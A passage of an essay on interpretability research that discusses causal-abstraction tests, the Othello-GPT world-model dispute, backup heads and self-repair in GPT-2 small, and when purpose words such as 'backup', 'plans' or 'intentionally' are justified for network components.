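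The proof shows only that such mappings exist, so the researchers also tried to learn them from data. They first used a version of the two-pairs task in which each input was a list of four numbers. A complex enough mapping reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

They then tried the Mary-and-John task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. A complex mapping aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised models of every size at 100% accuracy. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task. The largest model began to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping worked almost perfectly from the start of training.

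Linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. Some networks probably store information in other ways, though, which a test limited to linear mappings would miss. Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal justification for preferring linear mappings. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

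The complex mapping failed a better test, in which the researchers learned it on one set of names and tested it on another. If it had captured how the model tracks name order, the choice of names shouldn't have mattered. To support a claim that a network uses a structure, researchers should therefore learn the mapping first, then test it, without changing it, on inputs that differ in ways that shouldn't matter if the claim is true.

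### Stating the claim as a causal quantity

Some of these disagreements arise because sentences such as "this head represents the name" are vague. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should say exactly which quantity they are estimating, which changes to the network they are considering and which other explanations fit the same evidence. Their argument uses a three-level classification from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

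| Level | Example of a claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The neuron's activation predicts the name | A probe |
| Intervention | Changing the neuron changes the answer, on average, over these sentences | Ablation or patching |
| Counterfactual | The model would have given a different name in this sentence if the neuron's activation had been different | A comparison for the same sentence, with a stated choice of what to hold fixed |

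In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so they call these potential gaps and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Gong and colleagues tested joint removals of heads in GPT-2 small, using a single sentence template. Zeroing the eight backup heads lowered the margin by 0.30 logits when the name movers were intact and by 1.02 logits when they had been removed. "The network uses its backups" could refer to either result, so it helps to specify which. Neither figure supports the broader claim that the network uses them on ordinary text.

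Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without extra supervision, which seems too pessimistic for some claims about components. Researchers can run the same network on the same sentence with one activation changed, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. The harder part is deciding what the change means, including which replacement activation to use and whether to let later components respond.

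A different objection is that researchers don't need to recover the network's true variables. Nanda and colleagues (2025) take the pragmatic view that a method is worth using if it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is weak evidence about new situations unless the test rules out explanations that would fail there. For instance, a direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests is useful for controlling the model even if the model never uses that direction itself, but it may stop working on a new kind of request.

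### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute about whether a network uses a structure concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without giving it the board or the rules.

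After the model trained on about 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. Memorising games couldn't easily explain this, because a model that never saw one of the four possible opening moves in training still almost always predicted legal moves in games that began with it.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Flexible probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the model had random weights. Linear probes misclassified about a fifth, so the flexible probes may have been computing the board state themselves.

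Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed much of that worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked very well. The model predicts moves for both sides, so tracking "mine" and "yours" lets it use one set of rules for both. A probe for black and white would have to reverse its answer every other turn, which a linear probe can't do.

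The evidence that the model uses the board comes from interventions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported one disc differently, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results with a simpler edit, adding a vector to the activations.

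The impossible boards are especially informative. No training game contained them, so the later layers must be able to compute legal moves from the edited information. A patch that only pushed the activations through an unused path could change the predictions, but it would be unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves so reliably.

Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and their co-authors challenged the natural interpretation of these results in *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024). They found many neurons that seem to follow separate rules for particular squares. One kind of rule marks specific discs as flipped when a player has just moved to a certain square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Thousands of such rules can reproduce the game well without any general procedure, such as the one a programmer would write to check each line from a new disc anywhere on the board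 and flip the discs it traps.

These findings are compatible with the probing results, because "world model" has two meanings. It can mean that the network records the state of the board and uses it, which the interventions support, or that the network updates the board by something like the rules of Othello. In terms of causal abstraction, a collection of local rules carries out the update correctly on the positions those rules cover. On other positions, the network's update differs from the algorithm's, so rare positions are the place to look for such differences.

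*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later tested the model's knowledge of the board without looking for it in the activations. A model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after any two games that reach the same position with the same player to move, and it should distinguish games that reach different positions. The model trained on random games did well on these tests, but one trained on championship games did badly, even though it usually predicted legal moves. The championship model also performed much worse than the random-game model when the researchers forced unusual but legal moves into the game. Good players avoid most legal moves, so the championship data did less to make that model learn the whole board.

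In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what models trained on Othello carry over to new tasks. They gave the models a little further training on tasks that depended on the board. The models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When reconstructing a board, they often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

This makes sense given the training objective. A transformer can attend to all earlier moves at every step, so its activations after one move need only contain what helps to predict the next. They can omit a disc until it affects that prediction. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose legal moves. It gives less support to the claim that the model represents the complete board in a form it can use for any question about the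 game.

Harding's condition on misrepresentation suggests a further test. Researchers could collect the model's rare illegal predictions, check whether the probe shows a misread square in each case, and correct only that square. If the correction usually produced a legal move, the board representation would explain the model's failures as well as its successes.

### When correct networks differ inside

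Two networks can give the same outputs and still differ in how well their parts fit together. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers a clear comparison using small networks. Each network draws a single image by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its brightness.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the software produced variations of the networks that drew them. Over many generations, this produced recognisable pictures, including a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks of the same design to draw the same pictures, and the outputs were nearly identical.

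The researchers found the difference by varying one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder skull, some weights changed a meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth was open, without disturbing the rest of the face. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually warped the picture in a way that matched no recognisable feature. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation fractured, because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in separate pieces, and entangled, because features that should vary independently affect one another.

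Fracture can look like redundancy because both involve duplicate structure. If a network draws the left and right halves of a skull by separate calculations, neither calculation can replace the other, so damage to one side stays visible.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same defect, but pictures drawn by tiny networks can't establish this. The comparison also favours Picbreeder. Its visitors looked at variations of each image and kept the ones they liked, so a network that varied in attractive ways was more likely to leave descendants. Gradient descent was used only to match a single finished picture. The result may therefore reflect what each process rewarded more than how gradient descent behaves in general.

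Still, the example helps separate organisation from correct behaviour. The two skull networks give nearly the same brightness at every point, so we couldn't tell them apart using ordinary inputs. The advantage of better organisation appears only when something changes. We could measure it by training both networks to open the skull's mouth and comparing how many steps they need and how much else they disturb. This measure doesn't depend on whether a person finds the weights pleasing.

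A language model's organisation also affects how it handles text it was never tested on. A network that copies names in general should handle combinations of names and sentences it has never seen, whereas one with a separate rule for each common pattern may fail outside those patterns. One mechanism can also serve several tasks, as when the backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, but damage to it then affects all of those tasks.

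Researchers could apply the same standard to the claim that the backups in GPT-2 small take over the job of supplying the name. They would run the model on the Mary-and-John sentence, but replace the eight backups' outputs with those from a matching sentence about Anna, recorded with that sentence's name movers removed. If the claim is right, the model should still predict "Mary" when the name movers in the Mary-and-John sentence are intact, or at least shift only slightly towards "Anna". When those name movers are removed, it should shift strongly towards "Anna". If the apparent repair came mainly from the release of an opposing component, the replacement would have much less effect. The result would be more convincing if it held for names and sentence templates that the researchers hadn't used to identify the heads.

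## Purpose words: when they predict, and when they mislead

Someone can accept that GPT-2 small has no goal of repairing itself and still find it useful to describe the model as if it had one. To be useful, the description has to predict the network's behaviour better than a plainer one would, or nearly as well with much less effort, but it doesn't have to match any state inside the network.

### McCarthy's case for mental terms

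John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was an early defender of mental terms for machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considers it legitimate to say that a machine believes or intends something if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The statement is useful if it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it.

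A statement can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy describes a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. But the same beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways, so the description covers more machines than a wiring diagram would.

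Mental terms become more useful when something breaks. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. A plumber would check a different part of the system for each explanation.

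Interpretability researchers have every weight of the network they study. McCarthy considers the similar case of a program whose complete code is available, and gives six reasons for using mental terms even then. Only some of these reasons apply to the components of a language model.

| McCarthy's reason | Does it apply to attention heads and neurons? |
|---|---|
| The program's current state is hard to observe | No, because researchers can record every activation |
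| Simulating the program and its surroundings is too slow | Rarely, because running a small model with a head removed takes very little time |
| Mental terms allow general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish | Possibly, if the statements hold on new text |
| They are easier to understand than the code | Yes, because weights are even harder to read than code |
| They are close to what the designer had in mind | No, because engineers design the architecture but not what each head does |
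| They express how two programs differ | Possibly, if one model compensates for damage and another doesn't |

The case for purpose words depends mostly on whether they support true generalisations, because a description that is easy to understand has no advantage if it is wrong.

McCarthy would call a machine's output deliberate if changing the machine's intentions would have changed the output. Applying this definition requires a theory in which we can change the intentions and leave everything else alone. Ski instructors use such a theory when they agree that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. Researchers can change the attention heads in GPT-2 small, but they haven't found an intention to repair that they could change, so we have no reason under this definition to call the model's self-repair deliberate.

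### The intentional stance

Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. "The network tries to keep its answer right" is a description of this kind. We can also predict a system from its physical make-up, which is the physical stance, or assume that it will do what it was built to do, which is the design stance. "Head 10.6 is a backup" is a design-stance description.

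*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives an extreme example of how much effort the intentional stance can save. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells changes in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours switched on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. We could predict its next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or we could work out what a good player would do.

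The intentional stance saves a lot of work here because the alternative is laborious. It saves much less for a single attention head if a short mechanical rule already predicts what the head does. "Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared" is about as short as any description of the head's aims, and more precise.

A whole chatbot is more like the chess player. Jessica Hullman, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026), quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish, who argues that people can't interact with a language model in any interesting way without taking the intentional stance. Someone who asks for a recipe expects to get one, and is usually right, without knowing anything about the model's weights. But Frankish's argument is about conversations, so it gives no reason to take the same stance towards the model's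 attention heads.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that no level of description reveals the one true structure of a network, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing it up by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. By this standard, "plans" could be a good word for how a model writes a couplet even if it poorly describes what any of its neurons do.

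### When a pattern is real

Dennett disagrees with people who call the intentional stance just a convenient fiction, and he proposes a test for whether a pattern is really there. His example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. A computer then adds noise by changing some of the dots at random.

Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter method is to send a description of the bars and a list of the dots that don't fit. Each exception takes 10 bits, because 10 bits are enough to number 900 positions. More efficient codes exist, and if a proportion $p$ of the dots have the wrong colour, the best possible code needs on average about

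$$900\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits for the exceptions. The table leaves out the few bits that describe the bars themselves.

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data can be described more briefly than dot by dot, whether or not anyone has found that description. In his example of bars drawn in dots, the bars are still real when a quarter of the dots are wrong, although a naive list of the wrong dots would make the description too long to show this. At 50% the bars are no longer real, because knowing about them doesn't shorten the description.

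People often don't need the exceptions, so they can accept some error for a simpler description. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many mistakes. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but must do much harder calculations. If both make money, both patterns are real. Astrologers also see detailed patterns in events, but nobody has become rich by betting on them.

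*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work doesn't fit Dennett's picture of high-level models as compressed descriptions of fine-grained behaviour. The same problem applies to descriptions of self-repair, because nobody could reconstruct a network's activations from "the network repairs itself". At best, that description predicts a summary figure, such as the change in a logit. It is fairer to compare descriptions by how well they predict the same figure.

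Suppose researchers measure a component's contribution to the right answer at 100 levels of damage to an earlier component. If the results lie near a straight line, two numbers, the slope and the intercept, describe them with little error. If the contribution instead jumps suddenly, describing it takes three numbers: the contribution before the jump, the contribution after it, and the level of damage at which it happens. "The component steps in when needed" is simpler than either description, but it predicts only that the contribution will be higher after the damage.

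The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted in their true/false task predicted most of the variation at new doses, so they captured a real pattern with some error. The phrase "steps in when needed" also captures a real pattern, but more crudely. It would give the right direction for the counterweights but the wrong one for the relays, which made up about a quarter of the components with reliable slopes. The comparison is slightly unfair to the phrase, because the researchers fitted a separate line to each component.

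Dennett also shows that very different processes can produce nearly the same picture. A computer can print sharp-edged bars and then add noise, or it can start with blurred bars and sharpen them by repeatedly applying a majority vote to small groups of dots. The sharpened bars more often have edges one dot out of place. Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to ignore this difference and call both pictures a bar code.

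That is sensible for someone who only wants to predict dots, but researchers who ask whether a network has spare or opposing parts want to know which process produced the pattern. They should look for the equivalent of the misplaced edges, such as what happens when they damage the network half as much as usual.

### Purpose words in biology

Biologists have long used purpose words productively. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins writes about genes as if they had aims, provided that this language can be translated back into respectable terms. Such language can make a complicated prediction easy to see. For example, a female mammal's offspring may have different fathers, so when a fetus takes more than its share from the mother, the siblings it deprives are less likely to carry the father's genes than the mother's. We could say that the father's genes "want" a larger fetus than the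 mother's genes do.

David Haig and Chris Graham pointed out in 1991 that two mouse genes fit this prediction. One promotes growth before birth, and the copy from the father is the main active one. The other makes a product that removes the growth factor, and the copy from the mother is the main active one. In literal terms, "want" means that variants with these effects left more copies of themselves.

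The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in *Gene-Juggling* (1979) that genes can't be selfish any more than atoms can be jealous. She is right if we take "selfish" literally, but biologists can replace the word with a testable claim about natural selection. To do the same for "the network wants to repair itself", researchers would need to show that training strengthened the repair because it lowered the loss, and we don't yet have that evidence.

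People who study animal behaviour have a related practice, which Gordon Burghardt named "critical anthropomorphism" in the 1980s. They use human experience, together with knowledge of an animal's senses and way of life, to form hypotheses that they then test. Hognose snakes, for instance, roll over and appear dead when threatened. If a snake is pretending in order to fool a predator, it should track whether the predator is still watching.

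Burghardt and Harry Greene tested this with newly hatched snakes in 1988. The snakes took longer to recover when a person stared at them than when the person looked away. This is evidence against a faint of fixed length, so thinking of the behaviour as a pretence led to a useful experiment. The result doesn't show that the snakes meant to deceive anyone, because an inherited response to eyes would produce the same pattern.

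Purpose words can help interpretability researchers in the same way. Someone who suspects that other heads cover for the name movers will think of removing both groups together, and that experiment gave the best evidence that the backups are redundant. But the experiment would have given the same result whatever hunch had prompted it, so the result is not evidence that the hunch about purpose was right.

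### When avoiding human terms is a bias

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2025). They describe two ways researchers can wrongly deny that a model has an ability. One is to overlook something incidental that prevents the model from showing it, such as a confusingly worded question. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss the model's method as not genuine merely because people do the task differently.

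Simon, in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, observed that researchers in artificial intelligence probably used words such as "thinking" more freely than experimental psychologists did, because behaviourism had left psychologists suspicious of them. Jessica Hullman points out that nobody observes a person's "real" beliefs directly, so decision theorists in practice treat beliefs as the probabilities people give when asked. If we accept this working definition for people, we need a reason to reject a similar one for machines.

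This is a good argument against banning words such as "plans". If changing one state in a model changes both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it, refusing the word just because the model has no brain would be chauvinistic. It is a weaker argument for saying that a model "intentionally uses redundant neurons". The four conditions for intention don't require anything specifically human, but nothing found so far in redundant heads meets them.

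### McDermott's complaint

The best-known warning about purpose words came from within artificial intelligence. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised programmers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. If a programmer calls a routine UNDERSTAND, both the programmer and readers may conclude that the program understands something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested using a name like G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could still believe that the routine implements understanding.

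Attention heads already have neutral names, so we can describe a backup head without calling it a backup. Head 10.6 contributes three times as much to the right name after researchers remove the name movers. Someone who knew only this could reasonably conclude that the head's contribution depends on the name movers. They wouldn't conclude that the head is there in case the name movers fail, because that idea comes from the name "backup".

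We should be careful with purpose words because people see purposes so easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which simple shapes move around a screen. Viewers described pursuit, conflict and fear. Similarly, when an attention head in a late layer contributes more after the model is damaged, it can easily look as if the head is trying to repair the model.

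### Evidence about research papers

Myra Cheng and colleagues developed a way to measure this kind of wording in *AnthroScore* (2024). They hide the name of a system in a sentence and have a language model predict which pronoun would fit. The score compares the probabilities of human and non-human pronouns:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{human pronoun})}{P(\text{non-human pronoun})}.$$

A score of zero means that "he" or "she" is as likely as "it", and a positive score means that the sentence treats the system more like a person. Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to 15 years of research papers and found that scores rose steadily and were highest in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. Freire and colleagues report that Lujain Ibrahim and Cheng later found a similar rise in abstracts of papers on computer science and language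 models.

These studies measure how researchers write, not whether their claims are wrong. A sentence about a model that "answers questions" might score high without misleading anyone. "The backup compensates for the missing head" might score low because we also use such words for machinery, even though it suggests a purpose nobody has shown. Joshi and colleagues' review of 186 interpretability claims is more relevant here because it compared wording with evidence.

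There is some evidence that the choice of words can affect what people infer. Freire and colleagues cite work by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. Assigning responsibility is a different judgement from deciding whether a network repairs itself on purpose.

### Should researchers drop the words?

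In several recent papers, researchers call for a change in their field's vocabulary. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thoughts", and prefer "intermediate computations". According to Freire and colleagues, Kambhampati's group argues that the human terms have led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable research.

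*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, illustrates the concern. They trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. In one version, the steps in the training data came from unrelated mazes, yet the models performed about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better. Someone who called these steps the model's reasoning would probably have expected the wrong steps to make its performance much worse. The experiment used small models and artificial tasks, so it doesn't show that such text is irrelevant in large models.

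Freire and colleagues go further and suggest avoiding active verbs. Instead of writing that ChatGPT performs at a human level, researchers would write that they observe scores in its outputs similar to people's. I doubt this would help much with claims about components. "The valve opens" is active, and nobody takes it to mean that the valve has a purpose of its own. "We observe that the backup's output rises" avoids making the head the agent but keeps "backup", the most misleading word.

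Freire and colleagues still accept mental terms as shorthand if researchers state the terms' scope and don't treat a similarity in function as a claim about underlying capacities. Jessica Hullman suggests marking the doubt with phrases such as "so-called reasoning". Readers then know to be careful, but not what is happening instead.

Replacement words can also mislead. Some researchers compare language models to libraries to avoid suggesting that they think. Freire and colleagues note Lederman's reply that models also transform and recombine information, so this comparison can mislead too. "Compensation" sounds more neutral than "self-repair", but it can still suggest that something makes up for a loss on purpose. A better safeguard is to state what the word predicts and test that prediction.

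### Two descriptions of redundancy

The description "the network keeps backups in case of damage" needs some interpretation before it predicts anything. It suggests that the backups do little until a loss, that they cover the components whose loss would matter most, and that something in training made them useful. Its main rival, "some components oppose others in proportion", requires only that some later components read an earlier one's output and counteract it.

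| Question | "Keeps backups in case of damage" | "Some components oppose others in proportion" | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the response grow as researchers weaken a component? | Little at first, then a clear rise | Steadily from the start | Mostly steady, but two GPT-2 backups showed no reliable slope |
| Which components have cover? | Those whose loss would do most harm | Those whose output later components oppose | Many late heads, but apparently not induction heads |
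| How large is the correction? | About as large as the loss | Any size | Partial on average, but sometimes larger than the loss |
| What if training never removes components? | Little or no repair | Repair can still occur | A model trained without dropout restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers |
| What if researchers remove the suspected substitutes as well? | Much more damage than the separate removals would suggest | Less repair, but the substitutes needn't support the answer themselves | In GPT-2 small, 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects |

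The steady response is weaker evidence against purpose than it may seem. The purpose of a car's cruise control is to hold a speed, yet it adds power in proportion to any shortfall, even a small one. A straight-line response therefore rules out a spare that switches on suddenly, but not every mechanism with a purpose.

The components' contributions after the signal is gone are more informative. The four neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature still worked against the right answer once the core's signal had gone, though less than before. They produce some of the apparent repair, but the purpose word "backup" fits them badly because they work against the answer both before and after the damage.

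The evidence about which components have cover is weaker. If a network kept backups in case of damage, we would expect it to cover its induction heads, but Rushing and Nanda had only anecdotal evidence that these heads lack cover. Ahmad and colleagues found a link between a component's input weights and the steepness of its response. This link also fits the opposition description, in which fixed connections determine the response whether or not the damaged component is important.

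A better test would compare the two predictions across all the heads in a model. Researchers couldn't measure a head's importance simply by removing it, because effective compensation by other components would make an important head look unimportant. They could instead measure its direct effect, or remove it together with its suspected substitutes. The purpose description would be favoured if other components restore a larger share of the lost effect for more important heads. Opposition would be the better description if that share depends only on how strongly later components read and oppose the head.

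The two descriptions also lead to different predictions when the model is wrong. A network that aimed to keep its answer right would have no reason to restore a wrong answer after damage. An opposing component works against whatever the earlier components predict, so removing those earlier components should also remove the opposition, whether the answer is right or wrong. Ahmad and colleagues kept only statements that their models judged correctly, so they couldn't test this. Researchers could repeat the experiment on statements the models got wrong and measure whether the wrong answers recover too.

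Repair without dropout counts against the simplest version of the purpose description. Its defenders can reply that components sometimes fail by accident during training, as McGrath and colleagues conjectured. They can add that the network compensates for only some components, and that it sometimes overcorrects because it is imprecise. These replies are possible, but each one makes the description longer and less predictive. Dennett sees the same danger when someone defends a claim about a person's beliefs by inventing further beliefs. His example is the claim that a woman didn't think her gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

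In GPT-2 small, though, "backup" fairly describes how the model's output depends on the eight heads, because opposition to the right answer can't explain the result of the joint removals. The phrase "in case of damage" adds a claim about purpose, which the experiment doesn't test.

Neither description predicted Gupta and colleagues' finding that the largest Pythia model compensated for much less of its loss than the smallest did. The opposition description could explain this, but only if we knew how the opposing connections change with model size.

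### What each word commits a researcher to

The table gives a plain paraphrase for six common purpose words, the evidence that would justify each one and the mistake it encourages.

| Word | Plain paraphrase | Evidence that justifies it | False inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | A component that matters more to the answer after another is removed | It supports the answer, and removing both does more harm than the separate removals suggest | Training put it there in case the other one failed |
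| Self-repair | An ablation lowers a logit by less than the component's direct effect | Measurements of both effects, with the share due to normalisation reported separately | The network detects damage and fixes it |
| Suppresses | A component lowers the logit of a token that earlier components favour | A negative direct effect that weakens when researchers remove the earlier prediction | The token must be a wrong answer |
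| Plans | An early state influences a later word and the words leading up to it | Changing the state changes both | The model compares several options, or plans everything it writes |
| Tries | A system works towards an outcome and changes its method when one fails | Blocking one method leads to another, and changing the goal state changes the outcome | Any recovery after damage is an attempt to recover |
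| Intentionally | A state that represents a goal guides the choice of means | Changing the goal, or the represented link between means and goal, changes which means the system uses | A useful component must be there to serve a goal that the network has |
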